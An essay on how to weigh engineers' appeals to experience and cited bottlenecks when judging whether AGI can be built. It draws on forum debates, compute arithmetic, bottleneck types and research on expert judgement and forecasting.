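# Judging whether AI can be built when one side cites engineering experience and a few bottlenecks

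## What each side claims

A feasibility claim is a statement that people can, or cannot, build a given AI system by some date, at some cost and by some means. Engineers who design chips or write the software that runs on them often make such claims. They usually name two or three obstacles or encouraging signs, and otherwise rely on their experience in the field. Their critics tend to answer with long, explicit arguments. The dispute is awkward because the engineer may know a lot that they haven't written down, and the critic, whose reasoning is all written out, may never have built anything.

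A speaker appeals to experience when they offer their work in a field as a reason to believe a claim, in addition to the reasons they state. The object-level argument consists of the premises, numbers and inferences about the subject itself, which others can check without trusting the speaker.

A small case from December 2022 involves both engineering experience and a bottleneck. A newsletter writer on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI, had talked to a few GPU researchers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. According to the writer, the researchers expected computing power to peak, which made artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most or all of what people can do, "near-impossible".

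A reader objected in the comments that AGI was mostly possible, because the human brain already works at about the limit of efficiency. The newsletter's author replied that "near-impossible" was the engineers' opinion and disagreed with it too, but still saw the coming peak as a significant reason to doubt that scaling (larger models, more data, more chips) would lead to AGI by itself. The reader disagreed, arguing that a peak made it less likely that a small group in a basement could build AGI and limited what an AGI could do with a given amount of energy, but that scaling would still lead to AGI.

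The researchers, who develop GPUs for a living, claim that AGI will almost certainly never exist, and the only reason given is that computing power will peak. That reason supports the claim only if several unstated assumptions also hold. AGI would have to need more computing than chips at their peak can supply. Buying more chips, running them longer or writing better software would have to be insufficient to close the gap, and no other kind of chip could replace the GPU. The researchers may have had good grounds for all of this, but none appeared in the newsletter. Without their GPU experience, the remark would hardly have been worth passing on.

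How much is missing becomes clear from the way compute adds up. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, and the unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* gives the compute of a training run as a product of four factors:

compute = training time × number of processors × peak speed of each × utilisation rate

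The utilisation rate is the share of the time that the processors are working. A peak in GPU speed limits only one of the four factors. The newsletter confused a rate with a total when it compared a predicted peak of 10^15 FLOP per second for one chip with a requirement for AGI of 10^29 FLOP per second. It said the requirement came from the computation a human does in a lifetime, which is a total. If that total is 10^29 FLOP, ten million chips running at full speed, each at 10^15 FLOP per second, would finish in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. Ten million chips would be expensive and use a lot of power, but those obstacles require different evidence from a peak in chip speed.

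A speaker's authority matters most when reasons are missing. Once somebody has checked the whole object-level argument, authority adds little or nothing (statisticians would say the argument screens it off). Where nobody can check, the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the remark is if the claim is true than if it is false. If GPU engineers would complain about a coming peak at any conference, whatever the prospects for AGI, the ratio is close to one and the remark should change anyone's view only slightly.

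Insiders make the same kind of appeal to argue that AGI can be built. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on his blog that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" (quoted in TIME and Fortune, 2025). His claim has the same four parts. His standing comes from seeing his laboratory's unreleased work, and any unstated reasons would also lie in that work, which readers cannot see. People with the same speciality also disagree. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) featured two researchers known for making AI run efficiently on GPUs: Tim Dettmers, who argues in an essay that AGI will not happen, and Dan Fu, who argues in a reply that it will. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that developers vastly underuse the chips they already have, which is a point about the utilisation rate.

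### Restating the claim

The first step in judging any of these disputes is to restate the claim so that it names a system, a date, a cost and a route. A route is one way of reaching the system, such as training ever larger language models or simulating a brain. Claims made in conversation rarely name more than two of the four, and listeners fill in the rest themselves. In the LessWrong exchange, for example, the newsletter's author was thinking of a route (neural networks, trained on data, on GPUs), while part of the reader's answer concerned cost (what a group in a basement could afford). Both accepted the peak for the sake of argument but disagreed about what it was evidence against.

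The system being predicted is the hardest part of these claims to pin down, because many of them are about AGI, a term with no fixed meaning. OpenAI defines it, as quoted by TIME, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Fortune describes it as AI that can understand, learn and perform any intellectual task that a human can. A system that failed at one such task would not meet Fortune's definition but could still meet OpenAI's. OpenAI's definition may also include plumbing, nursing and driving, which are economically valuable, while Fortune's leaves out most of that work. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term once belonged to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

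In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold. Two months later Elon Musk announced on X that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a persistent critic of such announcements, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk was reacting to mathematics and LeCun to the physical world, so neither can refute the other until they settle whether physical work counts.

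The abilities of current AI systems are so uneven that the answer depends on the definition chosen. In *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter, thezvi covers a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that an Anthropic researcher produced with the company's model Claude. In the same issue, thezvi complains that AI systems remain remarkably bad at writing. Also in November, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

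One option is to replace the word with a measurement. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the index is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% at the benchmark's release, and Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The index is a fair proxy for "economically valuable work", but only for the part that people do remotely and by the project.

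Another common measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The success rate must be stated because the same model's horizon at 95% will be shorter, often much shorter. "No model will reach a 50% time horizon of one month on software tasks by 2030" is a narrower claim than "no AGI by 2030", and two people who disagree about it will at least mean the same thing by it.

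Changing the date, cost or route changes the claim just as much. The four statements in the table below are all taken as scepticism about AGI. The transformer in the second statement is the neural-network design behind today's large language models.

| Claim | What the speaker can still accept | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is impossible | Any amount of progress short of AGI | A principle that covers every machine and every method |
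| Not with transformers | AGI next year, from another design | Whether specific failures persist as transformers grow |
| Not by 2030 | AGI in 2032 | Growth rates, construction times, the length of development cycles |
| Not at a profit | AGI already running in a laboratory | Cost per task against what buyers will pay |

Few people defend the top row as it stands. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith did so in a 2022 book, arguing that the brain is a complex dynamical system of a kind that computers cannot model. This is at least the right kind of argument, because it concerns all computers, so if it holds, no clever design gets around it. But human brains are arrangements of matter that produce general intelligence, so an argument of this type has to show what a brain does that a computer could never reproduce, and a forecast about GPUs is irrelevant to that.

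Readers often take evidence for the second row as evidence for the first. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers, and 76% of them thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI. Voss (2026) cites the figure in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, a story about AGI being further away. But the question was only about scaling current approaches, so a researcher who expects AGI within five years from some new method could have given the same answer.

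Claims that lack a date tend to become claims about timing when challenged. In another LessWrong thread, a participant who worked on runtime software for AI models argued that limits on training tasks, hardware and robots would hold back a self-improving AI, and that a prominent writer on AI risk had no engineering experience and so did not understand these barriers. The participant conceded that intelligence could gradually overcome each barrier, and the other party suggested that ten years would be more than enough. By then they disagreed largely about how many years such a system would need to get out of control, though at first they had seemed to disagree about whether it could. Engineering experience bears quite differently on these two questions.

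The relevant figures on profit come from company accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Comparing that figure with revenue provides some evidence about the bottom row of the table, but almost none about the top row.

### Five kinds of bottleneck

Most of the obstacles that engineers cite are bottlenecks. A bottleneck is one input or step that limits the whole result, however much the others improve. If a program spends a fifth of its running time waiting for data, infinitely fast arithmetic would make it only five times faster. Bottlenecks come in at least five kinds, which need different evidence, so it helps to know what sort of number to ask for before testing any.

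The prediction that GPU speed will peak is based on physical limits. It comes from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which the LessWrong newsletter summarised just before its conference anecdote. The paper fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all of the progress. It then assumes that transistors cannot shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that a core needs some minimum number of transistors to work well. With both limits in place, the model predicts that GPU speed will level off between 2027 and 2035 at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second.

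The physical evidence for a limit like this can be very good, but it is harder to judge how much the limit covers. Epoch AI's model doesn't cover quantum computers or neuromorphic chips (which imitate the layout of neurons). It also leaves out the stacking of circuits in three dimensions and tensor cores, the specialised units that carry out the matrix multiplications in AI models. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, count tensor cores and find that Nvidia's datacenter chips doubled in speed every 1.43 years at 16-bit precision between the mid-2000s and 2025. They also describe how Nvidia began joining several dies in one GPU as its chips approached the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print. These findings don't refute the limit on transistors, but they do mean that it is different from the limit on useful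 speed for AI.

**Supply of an input.** Chips, electricity and training data can all run short. The evidence for a shortage is commercial, such as production figures, orders, prices and plans for new plants. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, had shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second. A shortage like this raises prices and delays the building of AI, but higher prices also draw in more supply. Users also learn to get more out of what they have. Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed, grew 4.6-fold. So someone who argues from a shortage needs to show how long it will last and why nobody will find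 a substitute.

Spending more money does not always make a step in building AI faster. If a new chip plant takes three years to build, a plant begun in 2029 cannot supply chips for a system due in 2030. The same kind of bottleneck occurs inside a chip, where data must travel from memory to the processor before any calculation can start. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which data makes this trip, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while the speed of 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.67 years. Over a decade, that is about an eightfold gain for bandwidth and roughly sixtyfold for arithmetic. The evidence to ask for is how long the slow step takes when measured, and whether it can run in parallel with others or be removed from the process.

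**Reliability.** Sometimes a system can do each part of a job but fails at the whole because it errs too often, as in LeCun's example of the driverless car. The relevant evidence is a failure rate over many trials and, better still, a diagnosis of the failures, since a low score may have a deep cause or a trivial one. Dettmers describes a case from his own work on coding agents. An open model with 8 billion parameters solved essentially none of the problems on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. Records of the attempts showed that the model kept miscopying function names, so its commands pointed at things that did not exist. Dettmers added a fuzzy search that matched each wrong name to the nearest real one, which raised the score to 7%. Making sure that every command ended with its closing tag raised it to 14%, and further repairs of this kind raised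 it to 24%, about the same as GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored at the time. The original score of zero had badly understated what small models can do. This does not show that every reliability problem is shallow. Self-driving has had far more effort behind it than one researcher's debugging, and the gap that LeCun points to is still there.

Some claimed bottlenecks are **missing know-how**, meaning that nobody knows the method. *We've Crossed the AGI Humility Threshold* (Whatcott, 2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said late in 2025 that after five years of scaling the field was "back to the age of research again", and that he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. This kind of claim is the hardest to weigh because there are no production figures for ideas, and a missing one might turn up next month or in thirty years. A speaker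 can make the claim more useful by saying exactly what current methods fail to do and what people have already tried. A speaker who cannot do so is only reporting that they do not know how to build the thing, and someone else might.

Of the five, only a physical limit can by itself support a claim of "never", and only for the approaches that run into it. Shortages and slow steps support claims about dates and costs. Problems with reliability and know-how can support almost anything from "not this year" to "not in our lifetimes", depending on their cause, so a speaker who cites them should say what the cause is.

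### Why "cannot" and "can" need different support

The claim that AI cannot be built is true only if something blocks every route to it. For AI to be possible, only one route has to work, but every step on that route has to succeed. Simple arithmetic shows where each claim tends to go wrong.

Suppose that three routes lead to some system, and that an engineer gives each an 80% chance of being a dead end. The system is out of reach only if all three are dead ends. If the routes are independent, the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. It is 0.8 only if the routes all fail or succeed together. Most real cases lie in between. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that one shared obstacle rules out all three routes, and that otherwise each has an independent 50% chance of failing. Each route is still a dead end with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, but the chance that all three are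 is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5^3 = 0.65.

The strength of an impossibility claim depends heavily on whether its bottleneck affects every route to AI. An electricity shortage would hurt anything that runs in a large data centre. Limited memory bandwidth hurts designs that move a lot of data but may not affect others. The peak that the GPU researchers describe would slow every approach that relies on faster individual GPUs, but it would have much less effect on approaches that use more GPUs, use them better, or use something else.

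A similar calculation applies to the optimist's case. If a plan has five independent steps, each 90% likely to work, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. A listener who hears the steps one at a time may still come away nearly certain, because each one sounds safe. Alternative plans help a great deal if they are independent of one another. With three such plans, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.41^3, or about 0.93. If all three depend on the same doubtful steps, the chance stays at about 0.59.

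Neither side's list is likely to be complete. The sceptic leaves out routes that nobody has thought of yet, and the optimist leaves out steps that nobody will notice until they fail. Each omission makes that side's case look stronger than it is. Adding a fourth independent route, also 80% likely to be a dead end, lowers the sceptic's figure from 0.51 to 0.41, and adding a sixth step at 90% lowers the optimist's from 0.59 to 0.53. A proof from physics can cover routes that nobody has listed, which no list of engineering troubles can do, however long. The optimist's equivalent is a working system, which shows that every step succeeded, including the ones nobody wrote down.

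Adding a deadline makes the sceptic's claim much easier to defend. A sceptic who says AI can never be built has to rule out every route that anyone might ever find, but one who says it will not be built by 2030 has to rule out only those that could be finished by then. The sceptic can ignore an untried kind of chip that needs a decade of development, for example, and the optimist loses the benefit of ideas that nobody has had yet. A deadline also means that either side's claim can turn out plainly wrong, whereas no number of failures can refute an undated claim that AI can be built, and only building it can refute an undated claim that it cannot.

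## How far the speaker's experience reaches

Most feasibility claims mix things an engineer has good reason to get right with things engineering could not have taught them. An engineer who reports that a chip spends most of its time waiting for memory has probably watched it happen hundreds of times. The same engineer may add, in the same tone, that nobody will ever get round the problem, which is a prediction beyond anything they could have observed. Psychologists who study experts can explain this difference fairly well.

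### When experience produces good judgement

Gary Klein studied professionals whose quick judgements were good, such as the commanders of firefighting crews, while Daniel Kahneman showed how often intuitive judgements were wrong. When they compared their views, they expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that skilled intuition develops only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next. The person also needs enough practice to learn those cues, with quick, clear feedback.

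Both conditions follow from their view that intuition is a form of recognition. A situation resembles earlier ones, and the person remembers the answer, often without knowing which cue prompted it. They describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers asked the nurses about specific incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So an engineer who cannot explain why a design will fail may still be right, and questions about particular past failures may reveal the reason.

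As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure each time that he could predict how the candidate would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt convinced by them after learning this. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent a person's information is, regardless of its quality, and weak, repetitive evidence can be very consistent. A listener therefore learns little from how sure an engineer sounds.

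Some environments are too irregular for anyone to learn. Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasts found experts no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting distant events. In other environments, people learn the wrong lesson because their own actions make their predictions come true. One early twentieth-century physician frequently had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he was right because he infected them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. Something similar happens in engineering when a manager thinks an approach is hopeless and doesn't fund it. The approach then produces nothing, and the manager seems to have been right.

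In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) observed that researchers with a low opinion of experts had mostly studied fields concerned with behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those with a higher opinion had studied static fields such as physics. He argued that experts do well when the subject is static and concerns things rather than people, the task repeats, feedback and objective analysis are available, and the problem can be broken into parts, but do badly when a task is unique, changing and open only to subjective analysis. His review found good performance among test pilots, soil judges and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts.

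Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. If they are right, a listener will learn little by asking whether somebody is an expert on AI, and it is better to consider each of the speaker's statements separately.

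### Three statements an engineer may make

Suppose an engineer argues that AI will soon stop improving because chips cannot fetch data from memory fast enough. The argument probably contains a statement about what fails today, an estimate of how hard the known fix is, and a claim that nobody will find another. The table applies some of Shanteau's task features to each.

| Feature of the task | "Memory limits this model's speed" | "The known fix will take five years" | "Nobody will find another fix" |
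|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Daily | A few projects in a career | None |
| Feedback | Within minutes or hours | Years later | Only if somebody finds one |
| Objective analysis | Measurements on the chip | Past schedules and budgets | Only where a physical limit applies |
| Stability of the subject | Same hardware on every run | Tools and staffing change | Covers methods that don't exist yet |

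An engineer who tunes software for GPUs can change one thing, run the program again and see whether it got faster. Someone who has done this for years has repeated the test thousands of times, so an outsider should have strong evidence before contradicting them about what fails today. The cause of a failure is less certain than the failure itself. For example, the near-zero score of Dettmers's coding model turned out to come from miscopied names. It helps to ask whether the speaker has examined the failures or only counted them.

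Engineers also get feedback on their estimates of difficulty, but slowly and on few projects. If a chip takes three years from first design to sale, an engineer can see six through in a twenty-year career, in different roles and with different tools. The sample is also biased, because projects judged too hard never start, so nobody finds out whether that judgement was correct. The difficulty of a fix also depends on how much effort goes into it, which is usually somebody else's decision. An engineer who worked on a problem with two colleagues may have a poor idea of what two thousand people could achieve. Estimates improve a good deal when engineers use records of how long earlier fixes took and how far their schedules slipped.

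An engineer who claims that nobody will find another fix gets almost no feedback on that claim. Each day without a discovery feels like confirmation, but those days would have passed the same way if the discovery were a year off. The engineer's own failed attempts make an easy solution less likely, but they are evidence about the methods the engineer thought of trying. An optimist who is certain that somebody will find a way is in no better position, because people in technology remember the many obstacles that were overcome more readily than the ones that remain.

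Klein's premortem exercise may help a little here. Members of a project team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. People come up with more criticisms when told that the failure is certain. An optimist about AI can use the exercise unchanged, and a sceptic can reverse it by imagining that the bottleneck had disappeared by 2032 and writing down how it happened. A sceptic who fills a page this way had an incomplete list of ways past the bottleneck. Klein designed the exercise for project teams, so applying it to a whole field of technology is an extrapolation.

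Kahneman and Klein observe that engineers, like weather forecasters, typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. Mistakes have direct consequences for them, and they know of other specialists who would do better. But the public mostly hears from the engineers who agree to such requests. A wrong forecast about AI in 2035 will also have much milder consequences for its author than a faulty chip would have for its designer.

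### Carrying authority into a neighbouring field

People who build AI hardware work close to the question of what AI can do, and this closeness can mislead them. In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) defines transitive expert error as applying reasoning that is sound in one field to another that looks similar but has different causes. Only experts can make this error. A novice tends to be cautious with an unfamiliar problem, but an expert recognises familiar features in it, and the recognition feels the same whether or not it is correct.

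Mars proposes two mechanisms. Experts judging a new field give too much weight to shared vocabulary and apparent patterns, and miss differences in what causes what. Their confidence also carries over, partly because other people keep deferring to them. Both effects should be worse when the two fields use the same words, when somebody wants an immediate answer, and when feedback takes years. All three conditions hold when a podcast host asks a chip designer about AGI.

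The word "scaling" shows how this can happen. Chip designers have long used it to mean making transistors smaller, while researchers who train language models use it to mean adding compute and data and making the models larger. If transistors stopped shrinking, scaling language models would become more expensive but would not stop, so a chip designer's statement that "scaling is over" can be mistaken for a claim about AI. Optimists can also generalize beyond their field. A researcher who has watched models improve at programming, where a computer can test an answer in seconds, may expect similar progress in a biology laboratory, where one experiment can take weeks.

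Mars also makes a stronger prediction, that experts in this position will do worse than people who know nothing about either field, and that thinking carefully won't help them because they will be using the wrong model. The paper has no new data to support this, though Mars says an experiment is forthcoming. The studies Mars cites support the prediction only partly. In one, surgeons recommended interventions far more often than internists recommended conservative treatment for identical cases. This suggests that training shapes recommendations, but not that a surgeon would do worse than a layperson. The weaker version is enough for judging feasibility claims, and it fits well with Kahneman and Klein's findings on fractionated expertise.

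The feasibility of AGI involves chip design, machine learning, neuroscience, energy supply and economics, so no single speciality covers it. If stepping outside one's speciality were disqualifying, nobody could discuss the question, including the engineer's critics. A listener can instead work out which of the speaker's statements fall inside the speaker's speciality, and trust those more than the rest.

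### Choosing between two experts

A non-expert often has to choose between specialists who disagree, as Dettmers and Fu do about AGI. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how someone can do this sensibly without becoming an expert, and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

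A listener can judge the **arguments** directly by checking whether the premises are true and support the conclusion. Goldman doubts that non-experts can do much of this, because many of the premises are what he calls esoteric, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether they are true. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and describes settling the issue for oneself as "extremely unpromising", because training gives experts such an advantage. That seems right for the whole question of whether AGI is possible, but too pessimistic about its parts. Figures for chip speeds, prices and construction times are public, and anyone who keeps track of units can see that the LessWrong newsletter compared a rate with a total.

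If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some standing, Goldman thinks a listener may reasonably treat this as indirect evidence that the first knows more, even if the listener can't judge the answers. He warns that speed and polish may only reflect practice at debating. In online disputes about AI, this test favours whoever writes the most. An engineer who posts a few sentences between meetings will look worse than an essayist who replies at length, regardless of who is right.

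**Agreement** among many experts is weaker evidence than it appears unless they formed their opinions at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, however many followers there are, because they would have agreed just as readily if the guru had been wrong. The GPU researchers in the newsletter attended the same conference and may well have read the same forecast, so several predictions of a peak from them may be little stronger evidence than one. The same may be true of researchers at AI laboratories who expect AGI soon, since they read each other's work and eat lunch together. A second opinion counts for more if the person holding it made separate measurements, or looked for flaws in the first argument and found none.

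Credentials and colleagues' recommendations are easy to look up, and they distinguish a chip designer from somebody who has only read about chips. They mislead when people apply them beyond the subject they cover. A doctorate in computer architecture certifies knowledge of that field, not skill at predicting inventions, for which there is no doctorate. Goldman also points out that credentials ultimately depend on agreement with whoever awards them, so they will not reveal a mistake that the whole field shares.

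Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Most people who make claims about AGI have no such record, because their claims are undated or not yet due. Where records exist, some may be good only by luck. If 1,000 people each made five yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, about 31 of them would get all five right. Repeating a forecast can also make a record look better than it is. Someone who says every January that AGI will not arrive that year will have a perfect record until the year it does, if it ever does.

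People arguing about AI turn first to the remaining source, interests and biases, and it needs more care than the others.

### How well people in AI have judged AI

The finding that AI experts are no better than amateurs at predicting when human-level AI will arrive comes from Armstrong and Sotala (2012), who analysed 95 dated predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* and reported that those of experts and non-experts were indistinguishable.

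The comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have used a column that recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". That label was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in their paper. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had made more than one prediction and so appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

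Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by the kind of person who made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups do look different. That doesn't show that the insiders are more accurate. AGI researchers may expect AGI soon because they know something others don't, or they may have entered the field because they already expected it. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, thinks the only substantial bias it can plausibly identify comes from this selection of optimists and from optimistic predictions being more likely to be published. Overall, it guesses that predictions about AI are less reliable than many kinds of prediction but still potentially fairly informative.

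The correction doesn't affect one part of the 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala's argument that experts should be expected to do badly at predicting when AI will arrive. That argument depends on the features of the task, not on the spreadsheet. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* reaches a similar conclusion from five case studies, and finds explicit models superior to expert judgement. Its five predictions were chosen because they were famous, so they can illustrate overconfidence without showing how common it is.

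Larger surveys suggest that researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In January 2024, AI Impacts published a survey of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. One group was asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group was asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and its 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Researchers who had to give a probability for a fixed year also tended to imply later dates than those who had to give a year for a fixed probability. The respondents seem to have worked out an estimate when asked rather than reported a settled one, and a lone engineer who gives a date on a podcast is probably doing the same.

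Forecasting tournaments come closer to measuring accuracy, because some of the questions resolve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from domain experts and from superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records on earlier questions. Four questions about AI benchmarks have since resolved. The experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Knowledge of the field evidently helped, though both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. But four results from one field over the same three years are a small sample, and a surprise on one makes a surprise on the others likely. The results also concern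 test scores, which may improve faster than the usefulness of AI at work.

Experienced developers can misjudge how AI affects even their own work, a much more familiar subject than AGI. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 real tasks. The developers expected the tools to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

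These were skilled people judging their own work shortly after doing it, but they lacked the right feedback. A developer sees how long a task took with AI, but not how long it would have taken without it. An engineer who says that a tool or a design change made a team much faster is usually in the same position, unless somebody ran the comparison.

The slowdown applies to those developers and the tools of early 2025, so it should not be quoted as a fact about current AI. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in 2026 that the results leaned towards a speed-up. It considered them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The finding about self-assessment does not depend on whether AI now speeds developers up.

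### The case for practitioners

The surveys and tournaments mostly asked for dates or for progress across a whole field. They didn't ask anyone to explain why a particular model runs slowly on a particular chip, which is the kind of question on which Shanteau's features predict good performance. So the fact that AI researchers contradicted themselves in a survey about the year 2116 is no reason to doubt a GPU engineer on memory bandwidth.

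Mizrahi makes a more general attack in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and so questioning why anyone should accept a claim because an expert makes it. Kahneman and Klein would reply that these biases operate where skill is missing, and that someone with a skilled response to a task will use it. According to Larrick and Feiler in *Expertise in Decision Making*, the consensus since the 1990s is that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

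Studies comparing experts with simple formulas need similar care. Kahneman and Klein discuss a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formula did better in about half, the human did better in 8, and there was no difference in the rest. They attribute the formulas' success to the noisiness of the tasks, which makes consistency matter a great deal. Where simple and valid cues exist, people who get enough practice and quick feedback will find them.

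Practitioners also catch errors that outsiders make without noticing. An outsider may assume that a chip reaches its advertised peak speed in use, or that two chips joined together will work twice as fast as one. Someone who has tried it will know what gets in the way. A long argument with one such error may be worthless, even if it looks far more rigorous than the engineer's brief dismissal. So when an engineer says that an argument ignores how the hardware works, the best response is to ask which step is wrong.

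"Tell me about the last time you tried to remove this bottleneck" will probably get a more informative answer than "Why do you think AGI is impossible?" Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, interviewed specialists to turn their judgement into written standards for evaluating AI. They found it useful to show people concrete examples and ask which cues and comparisons led to each verdict, rather than asking only for abstract principles. They work for a company that sells this kind of evaluation, but the technique comes from the same tradition as the interviews with the neonatal nurses.

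### Money, careers and friends

Goldman regards interests as legitimate evidence, and often the easiest kind for an outsider to find. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap doesn't by itself show that anyone slanted the results, because companies may have been better at choosing promising drugs to study.

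AI optimists' financial interests are easy to see. Laboratories raise capital on the expectation that their systems will become far more capable, their employees often hold shares, and chip makers sell more chips if customers share that expectation. Sceptics can have financial interests too, such as selling a competing kind of hardware, running a company that depends on small models being good enough, or earning a living from books and talks about AI's failures.

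Career interests also bias people's judgment in both directions. A researcher who has spent ten years on one approach will not want to conclude that it is a dead end or that a rival approach has made it unnecessary. Some engineers' skills would lose value if AI could do their work. Social rewards are harder to observe but may matter more from day to day. People look slow in some workplaces if they doubt that AGI is near, and gullible in some university departments if they expect it soon. Members of an online forum can earn approval by defending the group's view at length, and engineers can earn their colleagues' respect by dismissing the subject.

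Critics can find a motive for nearly every opinion. They can say that a GPU engineer who predicts that chips will stop improving wants to sound hard-headed, or that one who predicts rapid improvement wants to sell GPUs. Because a critic could find a motive for either prediction, the motive is no evidence about which one is true. It is also uncertain whether salaries shape beliefs, because people who believe that AGI is coming are more likely to take jobs at companies trying to build it. Salary and belief will then be correlated even if the salary never changed anyone's mind.

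Goldman's rule is narrower than the usual practice. A listener may favour the unbiased expert if there is excellent evidence of bias in one, no such evidence for the other, and no other basis for preferring either. Disputes about AI seldom meet that standard. A known financial stake is still a good reason to check a claim more carefully rather than assume it is wrong, and especially to look for omissions, since a speaker can mislead by selecting facts without saying anything false. Guesses about a stranger's vanity or fear are weaker grounds for doubt than a known financial stake.

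### Questions to put to an appeal to experience

- Which part of the claim does the experience cover: what fails today, how hard the known fix is, or whether anyone will find another?
- How many times has the speaker faced this kind of question, and how soon did they learn whether they were right?
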